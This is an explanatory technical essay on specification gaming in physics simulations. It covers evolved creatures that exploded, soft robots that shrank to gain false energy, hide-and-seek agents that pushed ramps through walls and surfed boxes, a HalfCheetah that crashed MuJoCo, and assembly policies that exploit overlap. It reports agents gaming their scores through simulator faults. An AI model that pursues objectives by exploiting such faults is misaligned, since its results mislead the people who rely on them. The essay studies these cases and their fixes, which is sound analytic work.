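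The explosions are good evidence that evolved movements can overwhelm a constraint solver, but weaker evidence that contact handling was the cause. The solver had to hold the joints together as well as keep surfaces apart, and the account does not distinguish between failures at these two tasks. Many of the successful creatures were also swimmers, which had no floor to collide with.

### Did evolution use the explosions?

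Taylor and Massey show that evolution produced creatures that exploded, but they don't show that it exploited the explosions. Selecting for distance favours stronger and faster movements, which bring a creature closer to the point where the solver fails. A creature can reach this point even if no explosion ever improved an ancestor's score. The program stopped simulating creatures as soon as they exploded, so we can't determine from the published results how well they would have scored.

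An explosion might have scored well, because the score depended mainly on how far the centre of mass travelled. If the wrong velocities had balanced one another, the centre of mass would have stayed in place while the parts scattered, but a solver that has failed to converge does not guarantee that they balance. In a deterministic engine, an explosion that scored well would also be as repeatable as a good swimming stroke.

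The biologist Ray used the same engine to breed block creatures in *Aesthetically Evolved Virtual Pets*, choosing the parents by eye, and showed that selection can act on explosions. One early creature had six flat panels in a row and six bars on either side, and it hardly moved. Ray selected for movement, which increased over a few generations until one descendant exploded. It had moved far more than any of its predecessors, so Ray chose it as the next parent and tried to breed the explosion out.

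Over the generations, the creature took longer and longer to explode, and finally it stopped exploding. Its descendant, Ladder13, kept what Ray calls a residue of the explosive tendency. Its panels shake, slide through one another, scatter and whirl, and then the shaking pulls them back into place. Two other creatures behave similarly but eventually explode.

The tendency to explode was thus heritable, and it varied gradually enough for a breeder to adjust it. A person chose the parents here, but a program that rewarded total movement would probably have picked the same one. Contact was probably not the cause, because Ray generally ran the system without collision detection after trying two methods and finding neither satisfactory. Ray's explanation is that structures in MathEngine explode when the forces are too great, which suggests that the joints were responsible.

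Turning off collision detection allowed a different exploit. Several boxes could occupy nearly the same space, and the program calculated water drag on all their surfaces, including the hidden ones. Ray reports that this produced very strong forces and unnaturally high speeds. Overlap can therefore distort a simulation even when the engine doesn't try to correct it.

### Warning counts and speed limits

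Taylor and Massey dealt with explosions by adding two checks to every test. MathEngine issued warnings when a breakdown was imminent, so their program counted each creature's warnings and ended the test if the total passed a threshold. The program also stopped the test immediately if it found signs that a creature had already exploded, such as very high velocities. The article doesn't give the thresholds.

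The program also ended some tests early to save time, for example when a creature had not moved after a third of the test. This rule does not protect against false energy, because a creature that gains such energy is unlikely to stay still.

A speed check and a count of solver warnings can both miss a modest gain in energy. The hopping machine with 1.5 J of false energy, for instance, never moved unusually fast. The warning count may miss it too, because when Baumgarte stabilization pushes a box out of the floor, the solver converges to exactly the velocity its rule specifies and issues no warning. An energy balance would catch such gains.

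With any fixed threshold, a creature that triggers almost enough warnings to end its test is not penalised for them, and if the same violent movements carry it further, selection will favour them. Ladder13 is an example of what can survive when a breeder rejects only complete explosions. According to Taylor and Massey, Ray kept creatures that violated the joint constraints as long as the engine could eventually restore them. Taylor and Massey's own warning count was stricter, since it could reject a creature before it came apart. Subtracting points for each warning would also penalise creatures that stay below the threshold, though the size of the penalty would be another arbitrary choice.

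Taylor and Massey found the next version of MathEngine much more stable. They still expected any evolutionary system of this kind to need stability checks, whichever engine it used, because all the engines they had tried had weaknesses that evolution would almost inevitably encounter.

### Later versions that restricted the creatures

Papers on two later reconstructions of Sims's system report no explosions and describe no speed filter. Both reconstructions restricted what the creatures could do. *Evolution of Virtual Catapults*, by Chaumont, Egli and Adami, describes creatures bred in ODE to throw a block as far as possible. Every hinge had a single degree of freedom, to make the simulation as stable as possible. The creatures evolved a wide range of throws, including one that began with a violent jerk and a somersault. A false push at the moment of release would add directly to the length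 of a throw, but Chaumont and colleagues measured distance and not energy, so they could have missed a small false gain.

Miconi and Channon imposed more limits in *A virtual creatures model for studies in artificial evolution*. Their program rejected any offspring with overlapping limbs that didn't share a joint, and generated replacements until one had a valid body. Sims's program had first tried to push such parts apart. Each motor drove its joint toward a chosen speed of at most 4 radians a second, with a cap on its force. The time step was 0.01 s, a fifth of the one Taylor and Massey used.

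Miconi and Channon also made the correction unusually gentle. They set the error reduction parameter to 0.015, compared with ODE's default of 0.2, and softened the constraints with a constraint force mixing value of 0.01. If these settings applied to contacts, the 1 kg box at rest 10 cm inside a wall would leave the wall at 0.075 m/s. With ODE's defaults and the same step, it would leave at 2 m/s, with about 700 times as much energy. The gentler settings would also make the floor soft. A 1 kg block resting on one contact would sink 6.5 cm into the floor, and the contact would act like a spring with four times the damping needed to prevent any oscillation.

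Each of the 15 runs tested about 500,000 creatures for 10,000 steps each, or about five billion steps per run, which gave the search many chances to find a rare fault. Fourteen runs produced creatures that could move about, and the most efficient of these jumped constantly. No explosions were reported, which suggests that the restrictions worked, but they all applied at once, so the results can't show which of them mattered.

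Miconi and Channon also propose judging a creature's efficiency by comparing the speed of its limbs with the speed of its whole body. If the limbs move much faster than the creature travels, it is wasting effort. False energy would distort this measure in the creature's favour. One of Sims's self-launching jumpers, for example, could travel far after a small limb movement and appear exceptionally efficient.

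## Soft robots that shrank to get a larger time step

Miconi and Channon gave every creature the same time step. In a later project that evolved soft robots, the simulator set each robot's time step according to the number of cells in its body. Evolution then produced tiny robots that were simulated with too large a time step, and they gained energy from the floor. The account of this case explains the source of the energy more fully than the accounts of Sims's jumpers or the exploding creatures.

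### Bodies built from soft cubes

*Unshackling Evolution* (Cheney, MacCurdy and colleagues, 2013) describes robots built from soft cubes, or cells, on a grid with 1,000 positions. The cells usually came in four materials. Two worked as muscle and changed their volume by 20 percent in a steady rhythm, one swelling while the other shrank. The remaining two were passive, one soft and one stiffer. The robots had no sensors, so the arrangement of the cells determined how they moved.

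A small network of mathematical functions laid out the body. The program gave the network each grid position's coordinates and distance from the centre. One output determined whether the position held a cell, and the highest of four others determined the material. If the cells formed separate pieces, the program kept only the most central one. Mutations altered the network, not individual cells, so a single mutation could remove hundreds of cells.

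A robot's score was the distance its centre of mass moved during ten muscle cycles. Each experiment had 35 runs with 30 robots over 1,000 generations, or about a million tests. In one experiment, Cheney and colleagues also penalized larger robots by multiplying the distance by 1 − n/1000, where n is the number of cells. A robot with 400 cells scored 60 percent of its distance, and one with ten cells scored 99 percent.

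The physics came from VoxCad, a simulator that Hiller and Lipson (2012) present in *Dynamic Simulation of Soft Heterogeneous Objects*. It treats each cell as a point with mass and rotational inertia, connects neighbouring cells with elastic beams, and moves the cells by semi-implicit Euler integration. The floor is a penalty contact only as stiff as the cell touching it. A stiffer floor would have required shorter time steps. Hiller and Lipson acknowledge that their choice lets some objects sink significantly into the floor.

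### How a smaller body gained energy

The account of the exploit comes from Lehman and colleagues, whose collection of anecdotes appeared in a journal in 2020. All four authors of *Unshackling Evolution* are among its co-authors, so the account is first-hand. It describes this chain of events:

1. To save computation, the simulator estimated how long a time step each robot could tolerate. It rated robots with more cells as less stable and gave them shorter steps.
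2. Robots evolved that had only a few cells, and the simulator gave them long steps.
3. During a long step, a robot's lowest cells moved into the ground before the program detected a collision.
4. The engine pushed the cells back up, which added energy that no muscle had supplied.
5. The robot vibrated and drifted quickly across the floor.

Lehman and colleagues don't explain how an upward push produced sideways motion. A likely explanation is that a robot meets no friction while it is briefly off the ground, so a slight sideways push from its muscles or from a lopsided body can carry it a little further with every hop.

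In the soft-robot simulator, unlike the other two, the robot's body controlled the time step and therefore the accuracy of its own test. Sims's simulator shortened the step when numerical errors grew. Taylor and Massey's step was fixed, although a creature with short limbs could make it too long for its joints. In the soft-robot simulator, a mutation that removed cells changed both the robot and the step, and the score combined the two effects. Scores within one population were therefore not comparable, because a robot with 500 cells and a robot with five were simulated with different numerical errors.

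*Unshackling Evolution* doesn't mention the exploit, the time step or any repair, and the anecdote gives no date, speeds or number of affected runs. The exploit may have appeared and been fixed before the published runs. One published gait, called Jitter, sounds similar. Robots using it bounced a rear section up and down to push themselves forward, and it never evolved in runs without a penalty on the body. However, Jitter robots had long bodies, often with a large rear section, unlike the robots of a few cells in the anecdote. The Jitter robots' muscles could also have powered the bouncing without false energy. Cheney and colleagues archived every evolved robot with the code and settings, so rerunning the Jitter robots with half the time step could show whether their gait relied on false energy.

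### How long a step can safely be

Engineers usually estimate the longest stable step from natural frequencies. For a single spring, semi-implicit Euler is stable while θ = hω is below 2. A network of masses and springs has many natural frequencies, and the highest one sets the limit:

h < 2/ω_max

Otsubo, O'Sullivan and Shire use the maximum frequency in the same way for simulations of many separate particles.

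Consider a straight row of identical cells of mass m, connected by plain springs of stiffness k, with ω = √(k/m). The limit depends on the number of cells as follows:

| Cells in the row | Longest stable step |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.41/ω |
| 3 | 1.15/ω |
| 10 | 1.01/ω |
| Very many | 1.00/ω |

The number of cells has some effect on the time step limit in very small bodies and almost none beyond ten cells. A solid block has a lower limit because each cell has more neighbours, but this limit also levels off as the block grows. Stiffness matters much more. Making the springs ten times as stiff cuts the limit to 32 percent of its former value, however many cells there are. The cell count is a poor basis for choosing the step because it doesn't measure stiffness or mass.

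It would be a better guide if more cells meant smaller cells. A cube with sides of length l has a stiffness of El and a mass of ρl³, where E is the elastic modulus of the material and ρ its density. Therefore

1/ω = l√(ρ/E)

which is the time a sound wave takes to cross one cell. Dividing a body into cells half as wide gives eight times as many cells and halves the stable step. The simulator's rule may have come from a comparison of this kind, though this is a guess. It fails when evolution removes cells and leaves the rest the same size.

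The rule that Hiller and Lipson published for VoxCad doesn't use the number of cells at all. For each beam, the program divides the stiffness by the mass of the lighter of the two cells and takes the square root to obtain a frequency. It then uses the highest of these frequencies:

h < 1/(2πω)

This keeps θ below 0.16, less than a sixth of the limit for a long row. By the formula for the bouncing ball, a floor contact at θ = 0.16 can add at most 0.6 percent to a cell's energy per bounce, even without damping. Such small gains are unlikely to explain the drifting robots, so the simulator in the anecdote probably used a different rule. The name VoxCad alone doesn't identify the step rule, because the engine later existed in several versions. *Simulating the Evolution of Soft and Rigid-Body Robots* (Kriegman, Cappelle and colleagues, 2017) describes a software package that includes multiple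 versions, since different research projects had modified the code.

Under the published rule, a robot's body still affects its time step, because a robot without stiff material can have a longer step. *Generating Freeform Endoskeletal Robots* (Li, Kong and Kriegman, 2024) reports that the stiff cells in the 2013 robots were about ten times as stiff as the soft ones. A robot made only of soft cells could therefore have a step about three times as long as one with adjoining stiff cells. The longer step is mostly harmless, because the floor under a soft cell is soft too.

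A single stiff cell at the bottom of a soft body is an exception. VoxCad's averaging of the two materials makes the beam between them only 1.8 times as stiff as a beam between soft cells, but the floor under the stiff cell is ten times as stiff as under a soft one. At that contact, θ could reach 0.37, and a bounce could add as much as 3.6 percent. Including floor contacts in the search for the highest frequency would remove this exception.

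### One cell landing at two step sizes

The published accounts don't give the mass, stiffness or time step of the drifting robots, so this calculation is only illustrative. It uses the soft material that Li and colleagues chose for a later simulator, with cells 1 cm wide, a density of 800 kg/m³ and an elastic modulus of 30,000 Pa. Each cell then weighs 0.8 g and has a stiffness of 300 N/m, so ω is 612 per second.

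Suppose one cell lands at 0.5 m/s, with a kinetic energy of 0.1 mJ, and the program last checked it just as it reached the surface, which is the least accurate timing for the first overlap. The calculation leaves out gravity, damping and the rest of the body. The shorter step in the table is the longest that VoxCad's published rule allows.

| | Step of 0.26 ms | Step of 2 ms |
|---|---|---|
| θ | 0.16 | 1.22 |
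| Depth when first detected | 0.13 mm | 1 mm |
| Energy in the floor's spring at that moment | 0.0025 mJ | 0.15 mJ |
| Kinetic energy after the bounce | at most 0.101 mJ | 0.156 mJ |

With the longer step, the floor's spring holds more energy at first contact than the cell had on arrival, and the cell hasn't slowed down yet. The next update removes some of this excess, but the cell still leaves the floor at 0.63 m/s, fast enough to rise 2 cm, compared with 1.3 cm after a perfect bounce. As with the ball on the spring floor, other timings would make the cell lose energy.

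Checking whether the body holds together might not reveal the problem. With plain springs between the cells, a two-cell robot is stable up to a step of 2.3 ms, and a row of ten up to 1.65 ms. At 2 ms, the row would fly apart, while the pair would stay intact but could still gain energy at each landing. (VoxCad's beams also resist bending, which lowers both limits.) Small bodies can therefore hold together at somewhat longer steps, as the simulator's rule implied, but their contact with the floor doesn't tolerate those longer steps.

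Longer steps also save very little computation for small robots. Hiller and Lipson measured about 500,000 cell updates a second on one processor thread. At a step of 0.26 ms, simulating a 1,000-cell robot for one second would take about eight seconds, and a million such tests would take about three months. Simulating a five-cell robot for one second would take about 0.04 seconds. The rule thus gave the least accurate tests to the robots that needed the least computation to simulate accurately.

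### The three repairs

Lehman and colleagues report that the team increased the damping at ground contact, raised the minimum body size, and adjusted the calculation of the time step to reduce ground penetration. They don't give values for these changes or report testing them separately, so how much each one contributed is unknown.

**Changing the step calculation** is the only repair aimed at the cause. If no body can get a time step too long for its floor contacts, shrinking no longer brings false energy. The account doesn't give the new formula, so it is unclear whether the change achieved this. Limiting the step for stability alone would not be enough, as the two-cell robot shows.

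Some engineering software also limits movement. According to Itasca's *Timestep Determination*, the program keeps the step short enough that no piece moves more than a set distance in one cycle, so that contacts form properly. With a limit of 0.1 mm, the cell landing at 0.5 m/s would need a step of 0.2 ms, and a cell landing twice as fast would need 0.1 ms, so faster robots would be tested more accurately.

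Raising the minimum body size rules out the longest time steps, but the smallest permitted robots still get the longest steps that remain, so the exploit is only harder to reach. The fix is safe only if those steps are short enough for the stiffest material in use, and a new material could bring the problem back.

Searches often settle at such a limit. Li and colleagues rejected robots with fewer than two joints, and on flat ground their search produced snake-like robots with exactly two. They attribute this to simple bodies being easier to control, and there is no sign that false energy played a part. But if a simulator fault favours small bodies, a search with a minimum size will probably produce many robots just above it.

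**More damping** removes energy after the contact has added it, but with a long time step it can make the problem worse, as it did for the bouncing ball. The table shows the effect on the illustrative cell, with the damping force again based on the old velocity. A damping ratio of 1 is just strong enough to prevent oscillation.

| Damping ratio | Energy kept in continuous time | Energy kept with a step of 2 ms |
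|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 156% |
| 0.2 | 28% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 3% | 298% |
| 1 | 0% | 870% |

A damping ratio of 0.2 happens to give almost the right answer, but with a ratio of 1 the cell leaves the floor at nearly three times its landing speed. VoxCad's documentation warns of instability only for ratios above 1, which is reasonable for the short steps of the published rule. In this example, extra damping reliably fixes the error only once the step is short.

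Whatever rule sets the time step, researchers could also retest the best robot from each run at half that step and reject it if its speed dropped sharply. In an experiment with 35 runs, this would add only 35 tests to about a million.

### How later platforms set the step

*Evolution Gym* (2022), a benchmark for designing two-dimensional soft robots, uses the same time step for every body, so a robot can't get a longer step by changing its body. The simulator makes 1,500 updates per simulated second, and the controller acts on every thirtieth. All mass points have the same mass, and the springs take their stiffness from a short list of materials, so the developers can work out in advance which combination needs the shortest step.

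A fixed step doesn't guarantee correct energy, however. *Evolution Gym* uses penalty contact, and to save computation it calculates the contact forces once before each update and holds them constant until the next. Gillespie and Cutkosky found an energy leak of the same kind in virtual walls. For a single undamped mass on a spring floor, the energy grows on average by a factor of

1 + θ²/2

per update in contact. A more accurate integration rule, such as the fourth-order one in *Evolution Gym*, doesn't help, because the force stays constant throughout the update. Drag and friction may absorb the gain.

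Other features of *Evolution Gym* discourage extreme movements. The simulator moves each muscle only part of the way towards its target at every step, which favours long, smooth motions over sudden jerks. If a robot folds into itself, it loses three points and the test restarts. This penalty changes the score but not the contact physics.

In a later VoxCad experiment, reported in *Material properties affect evolution's ability to exploit morphological computation* (Corucci, Cheney and colleagues, 2016), soft robots grew towards light sources. Among robots that reached the lights equally well, selection favoured those with fewer cells. The program fixed each robot's base to the ground to rule out locomotion, so robots could not vibrate across the floor. To keep the simulation stable, Corucci and colleagues also limited how much a cell could grow or shrink in one time step. Because this limit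 applies per step, not per second, halving the step would double the maximum growth rate. If a robot's body affects its time step, the body can therefore also affect how fast the robot grows.

Li and colleagues added bones to soft robots. Real bone is about ten million times as stiff as fat, so simulating it with elastic cells would shorten the stable time step by a factor of about 3,000. They modeled the bones as rigid bodies instead and held the joints together using a constraint solver with Baumgarte stabilization. The stabilization removes 1 percent of the error per step, a twentieth of ODE's default. Their list of simulation settings includes the cell size, the materials and the number of solver passes, but not the time step, so readers can't calculate θ for the soft cells or how fast the correction pulls a joint back together.

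## Hide-and-seek agents and other learned policies that launch or hover

The soft robots had no sensors, so they repeated the same muscle rhythm regardless of the forces from the floor. A policy trained by reinforcement learning usually observes its surroundings and can adjust before each contact. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes the best-known example, a game of hide-and-seek that the AI company OpenAI ran in MuJoCo. OpenAI announced the result in a tweet, quoted by The Sociable, which said the agents had used tools "to break our simulated physics". That phrase covers several faults, only some of which involve contact.

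### Six strategies in 458 million games

Hiders tried to stay out of the seekers' sight. According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, each team had one to three agents, a game lasted 240 moves, and the seekers couldn't move for the first 96. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use* reports that after this preparation phase, hiders received +1 if all of them were hidden and −1 if a seeker saw any of them, and seekers received the opposite. Agents could grab boxes and ramps and lock them in place, but earned nothing directly for doing so. They moved by applying a horizontal force to themselves and turning about a vertical axis, as the technology site Packt Hub explains.

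The strategies appeared in this order:

1. Seekers chased and hiders ran away.
2. After about 25 million games, hiders built shelters from boxes and movable walls.
3. After another 75 million, seekers used ramps to get over the walls.
4. About 10 million games later, hiders moved the ramps to the edge of the arena and locked them there.
5. After 380 to 390 million games in total, seekers climbed a locked ramp, stepped onto a box and rode it to the shelter, which OpenAI calls box surfing.
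6. After 458 million, hiders locked the boxes as well.

About 270 million games passed between the fourth strategy and the fifth. Quanta Magazine reports that the researchers had suspected by then that nothing more would happen. Batch size, the amount of data used for each training update, also mattered. With the two smallest batch sizes that OpenAI mentions, agents never reached the fourth strategy in the allotted number of games. An environment that looks sound after 100 million games, or after training with small batches, may therefore still contain faults that agents would exploit in a longer run.

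### Which exploits involved contact

Hiders found a way to remove ramps from the arena. OpenAI blamed MuJoCo's contact physics, in a caption that Dharna and colleagues reproduce. Thor Benson reported in the news site Inverse in 2019 that the hiders pushed the ramps through the outside walls at certain angles.

This is a failure of contact handling, but it needn't involve any false energy. An engine generally separates two overlapping bodies along the shortest way out. Once a ramp is more than halfway through a thin wall, the shortest way out is on the far side, so the correction pushes it through. Getting a ramp that far in is hard. With MuJoCo's default contact settings, a steady 500 N would press a 1 kg ramp only about 1 cm into a wall, and a ramp hitting the wall squarely at 3 m/s would sink about 2 cm. The hiders may have needed an awkward angle because the engine computes the direction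 of the push less reliably at a corner.

Box surfing has a different cause. OpenAI explains that agents could apply force to themselves whether or not they were on the ground. A person standing on a box can't drag it along steadily by pulling on it, because the pull on the box and the reaction on the person cancel. The agent's force had no opposite force on another body to cancel it, so an agent that had grabbed the box took the box with it. An energy balance would not reveal this error, because the actuator did all the work, but a momentum check would.

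Hiders also learned to run away forever. Dharna and colleagues report that early versions of the arena had no boundary, so hiders grabbed a wall and ran backwards behind it. The researchers added outer walls and a penalty for leaving the play area. Dharna and colleagues describe no fix for the ramp exploits, but the hiders countered box surfing by locking the boxes.

According to OpenAI's caption, as copied by Packt Hub and Tech Monitor, seekers learned to launch themselves upward by running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle. The caption about the hiders mentions contact physics, but this one doesn't give a cause.

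### What could launch a seeker

Ramps launch runners in reality too. An agent that runs up a 30° ramp at 5 m/s leaves it with an upward speed of 2.5 m/s and rises another 32 cm, even if the simulator handles contact correctly.

The force that made box surfing possible could also have caused the launch. Suppose it pushes the agent horizontally with twice the agent's weight up the same ramp, which is 1 m long at the base. Even if the ramp is frictionless, so that a real runner would slip, the agent accelerates from rest to 5.3 m/s at the top and then rises another 36 cm. The actuator supplies all of this energy.

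MuJoCo's soft contacts are a third possible explanation. Under the default settings, and with a short time step, a body that starts at rest with an overlap of depth d leaves at about 18d per second, so an overlap of 10 cm gives 1.8 m/s. A rise of 50 cm would take an overlap of 17 cm, which is a lot for a small agent. An agent squeezed into a 30° gap between an immovable wall and a steep, immovable ramp would need less. To separate from both surfaces at once, it has to shoot out along the gap, and the same overlap gives about 3.7 times the speed. Just under 5 cm in each surface would then be enough for the 50 cm rise. A wider gap gives less speed, which would fit a launch that works only at the right angle.

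Even this launch might involve no false energy. MuJoCo's default contacts are heavily damped, so pressing a body slowly into one surface and letting go returns less than 1 percent of the work, or less than 5 percent in the narrow gap. There is a net gain only if creating the overlap takes less work than the contact gives back. That could happen if the agent turned slightly and the measured depth at a corner jumped. Otherwise the contact turns the actuator's horizontal push into upward motion and loses most of the work.

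No published energy measurement shows which explanation is right, and OpenAI's post doesn't give the physics time step. Anyone with a recording of the agents' actions could test the explanations by replaying a launch and switching off the seeker's force just before it touched the wall. If the seeker then left the wall with more energy than it had before touching it, the contact supplied the difference.

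### A cheetah that crashed the simulator

A later case in MuJoCo produced an error message as well as a video. *On the Importance of Hyperparameter Optimization for Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Rajan and colleagues, 2021) studied agents that learn a model of their environment and use it to plan. Such methods have dozens of settings, which researchers usually choose by hand, but Zhang and colleagues used a program to search for good ones.

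One of the tasks was HalfCheetah, in which a flat, two-legged figure with six motors has to run as fast as possible. AIhub's *The importance of hyperparameter optimization for model-based reinforcement learning* (2021) reports that the tuned agent broke MuJoCo. After 40.42 simulated seconds, the engine logged a warning that the simulation was unstable because an acceleration was huge or not a number. Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers, shows the cheetah in Interconnects' *Setting ourselves up for exploitation* and calls its solution flashy.

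The warning proves that the simulation failed, but not that contact caused the failure. It identifies the first coordinate, which in this task is the torso's horizontal position, but an error in one acceleration can spread through the whole body within a step, so the fault may have begun in a joint or a foot. The warning also does not show that the agent gained anything from the instability. As with Taylor and Massey's exploding creatures, the score rewards speed, and the agent may have moved too fast for the solver to handle.

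Researchers still use HalfCheetah, sometimes with long time steps. *FlowOpt Policy* (2026) simulates it in a GPU version of MuJoCo, with two 25 ms steps per action. The 2021 run presumably used a different step, because 40.42 s is not a multiple of 25 ms. A foot moving at 3 m/s travels 7.5 cm in 25 ms. Elle Miller (2026), in *The art of robot reinforcement learning*, recommends at least 240 physics steps a second for contact-heavy tasks, or at most about 4 ms per step. MuJoCo softens its contacts when the step is long, so a 25 ms step doesn't by itself make the cheetah unstable.

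The score used in *FlowOpt Policy* would not discourage a launch, though. It rewards forward speed and penalises the torso for tilting or for dropping more than 30 cm below its resting height, but not for rising, so a cheetah that travelled through the air with a level back would not be penalised.

### Hovering without touching the ground

There is little documentation of learned hovering, and one apparent case was actually sliding. Dharna and colleagues describe how Batra and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to find as many different gaits as possible, sorted by the share of time each foot spent on the ground. A share of zero for both feet seemed impossible. Batra's team then removed the rule that ended a test when the torso dropped too low. The humanoid immediately fell over and slid along on its hips, holding its torso and hands in the air, with almost no foot contact. An earlier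 evolutionary search had found a similar way to move for a six-legged robot, which turned upside down to avoid using its feet.

Neither robot relied on faulty physics. Both cases show that a foot sensor reading of zero is poor evidence of flight, and that a test for hovering has to check every part of the body for contact.

The force on the whole body is a better test. While a robot moves steadily at a constant average height, the upward force from outside must on average equal its weight. If the robot stays up by pressing its limbs into its own body, with nothing else touching it, the engine has applied unequal forces to the two sides of a contact. Pressing against the floor can also make a robot appear to hover, by producing tiny hops. A 20 ms hop needs a take-off speed of only 0.1 m/s and rises half a millimetre, too little to see in most videos. If each landing absorbed all the energy,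 the robot would need about 0.005 J per kilogram at every contact to keep going. Under MuJoCo's default settings, an overlap of about 5 mm would provide that speed. The robot would spend most of its time free of friction and might look as if it were gliding.

### Grading the evidence

The cause is better established for some of these anecdotes than for others. Here, "measured" means somebody recorded the relevant energy, force or overlap, "diagnosed" means the researchers who ran the experiment named a cause, and "seen" means only the behaviour is on record. Every case in the table ran in MuJoCo except possibly the humanoid, for which Dharna and colleagues don't name the engine.

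| Behaviour | Likely cause | Reported repair | Evidence for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiders push ramps out of the arena | Contact failure | None | Diagnosed |
| Seekers launch upward | Ramp, actuator or contact | None | Seen |
| Seekers surf on boxes | Force applied off the ground | None, but hiders lock the boxes | Diagnosed |
| Hiders run away forever | Arena without a boundary | Outer walls and a penalty | Diagnosed |
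| Cheetah makes the simulation unstable | Unknown | None | Failure logged, cause not diagnosed |
| Humanoid slides on its hips | Missing height rule | None | Diagnosed, with foot contact measured |

None of these cases includes a measurement of false energy. It was measured in de Jong's bouncing ball, but only diagnosed in Sims's jumpers and the drifting soft robots. Contact faults in learned policies can be measured. For example, *Midas* (2022) tracked a peg's position and showed that an assembly policy trained in Bullet often succeeded while the peg overlapped its container.

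Lambert mentions that the cheetah entered DeepMind's collection of specification gaming examples, the company's term for behaviour that satisfies an objective literally but not as intended. The collection had around 60 examples by 2020 (Google DeepMind, 2020). Inclusion shows that a result surprised its designers, but any of the causes in the table could have produced it, so inclusion doesn't improve a case's grade.

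The grades also affect what we can conclude about learning from the hide-and-seek experiment. The shelters and the ordinary use of ramps don't depend on any known fault, but box surfing and the defence against it depend on a force that no physical agent could apply. So the experiment is good evidence that competition can produce a long series of new strategies, but weaker evidence that the later ones would work in a physical world.

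### Why feedback makes an exploit repeatable

Lambert emphasises the difference between open-loop control, which runs a program without measuring anything, and feedback, where the current state affects the next action. The difference matters for exploits that depend on precise timing, as with the ball on the spring floor. At θ = 1.2, that ball gained energy only if it crossed the surface within a window covering 56 percent of a time step.

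Suppose a hopping machine lands at 3 m/s with a step of 1/60 s, so it moves 5 cm per step. Small disturbances shift each landing by about 5 mm. If the machine repeats a fixed motion and the shifts accumulate, they typically total 25 mm after 25 hops. That is half a step, so the timing is roughly random and only slightly more than half the landings gain energy. A policy that measures its height and corrects half of the remaining error at each hop keeps the typical error below 6 mm. If it aims for the middle of the window, almost every landing gains energy.

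If the simulator is deterministic and every test starts from the same state, a fixed motion can repeat a lucky contact exactly. Changing the starting position slightly would usually reveal that the motion depends on that contact. This test is weaker for a policy with feedback, which can adjust its movements to recover the favourable timing. The seekers' launch probably needed feedback, because an agent had to bring a movable ramp to the right angle against a wall, though OpenAI's caption gives no success rate.

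Noise in the policy's observations can prevent it from timing a landing precisely. At 3 m/s and a step of 2 ms, the foot moves 6 mm per step, so errors of a few millimetres in its measured height are enough to do this. Such noise doesn't remove the average energy gain that the spring floor gives even to randomly timed landings, and it hardly affects exploits that force a deep overlap.

Limiting the overlap itself is more direct. *ConCent* (2026), a method for training robot arms from a single demonstration, penalises unnecessary contacts between objects and ends a training run early if bodies penetrate each other severely, so a policy collects no further reward after a deep overlap. The limit must be smaller than the overlap the exploit needs, which could be less than 5 cm for a seeker squeezed between a wall and a steep ramp.

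## Assembly robots trained to avoid overlapping parts

In simulated assembly, an overlap of less than a millimetre can decide whether a part goes in. In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained policies in simulation to put pegs into holes and gears onto shafts, then ran them on a real robot arm. Their training method penalises overlap between the parts. The alternative is to use a simulator that makes overlap impossible.

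### What a policy gains from overlap

The pegs are 8 to 16 mm wide and the holes 0.5 to 0.6 mm wider, so a centred peg has about 0.25 mm of room on each side. The physics ran at 120 steps a second, the highest rate Tang and colleagues found practical on their computers. At that rate, a peg moving sideways at 3 cm/s crosses that gap in one step, so small overlaps are common.

Overlap can get a misaligned peg into the hole. Suppose a peg comes down 1 mm off-centre. In reality, its flat end would land on the rim and stop. In the simulator, the arm presses the peg into the rim, and the engine typically separates the two along the shortest way out. The peg overlaps the rim by 0.75 mm sideways, so once it is more than 0.75 mm below the surface, the shortest way out is sideways into the hole, and the correction aligns the peg. If the correction is too weak, the peg may slide down with one side inside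 the wall.

A simple calculation shows how much this could help. Suppose a policy lowers a round peg straight onto the measured position of the hole, and the measurement is off by up to 1 mm along each horizontal axis, the range of noise used in training. The peg goes in if its distance from the hole's centre is less than 0.25 mm plus whatever overlap the simulator tolerates.

| Tolerated overlap | Chance of insertion |
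|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 0.5 mm | 44% |
| 1 mm | 97% |

In a simulator that tolerates 1 mm of overlap between parts, the policy could skip searching for the hole by touch, which it would have to do on a real robot.

False energy is a minor problem in these assembly tasks. Removing a 1 mm overlap in a single step of 1/120 s gives a peg a speed of 0.12 m/s, enough to lift it by 0.7 mm. This gain would barely show in an energy balance, and capping the push-out velocity would leave the peg inside the wall for longer. The success test checks the peg's height and position but not whether the peg overlaps the socket.

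### The simulation-aware policy update

Tang and colleagues call their remedy a simulation-aware policy update. For each training episode, the program does the following:

1. It samples 1,000 points on and inside the peg and converts their positions to the socket's coordinates.
2. For every point that lies inside the socket's material, it calculates the distance to the nearest surface.
3. It takes the largest of these distances as the overlap depth d.
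4. If d is more than 1 mm, it leaves the episode's return, or total reward, out of the policy update.
5. Otherwise it multiplies the return by

weight = 1 − tanh(d/ε)

The constant ε sets how quickly the weight falls as the overlap deepens. If ε is 1 mm, for example, the weight is 1 without overlap, 0.90 at a depth of 0.1 mm, 0.54 at 0.5 mm and 0.24 at 1 mm. Because the program checks only sampled points, it can miss the deepest part of an overlap, especially at a sharp edge. The definition of d is also inconsistent, since it is the maximum depth in the main text but the mean depth in the list of rewards.

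The weighting works only if returns are positive. *IndustReal* rewards alignment with the negative logarithm of the average distance between the peg and its goal, which is positive when that distance is less than one unit. If the reward were the negative distance itself, returns would be negative, and deeper overlap would improve the score because the smaller weight would bring it closer to zero.

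Tang and colleagues compared four versions of peg-insertion training: a baseline that ignored overlap, the 1 mm filter alone, the weighting alone, and both together. They tested each version in simulation with five random seeds and 1,000 trials per seed. They calculated success rates with overlap limits of 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 mm and with no limit. The baseline, the filter alone and the weighting alone each stayed below 40 percent, both at the 0.5 mm limit and with no limit. The combination reached 84.9 to 87.6 percent at every limit.

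The experiment shows that handling overlap properly made the task much easier to learn, but not that the baseline policy exploited overlap. If the baseline had learned to force pegs through the rim, its success rate would have been high with no limit on overlap and much lower with a strict one. All four versions used the same alignment reward and the same curriculum, which gradually raised the peg's lowest starting height. Removing the curriculum lowered success less, from 88.6 to 66.8 percent.

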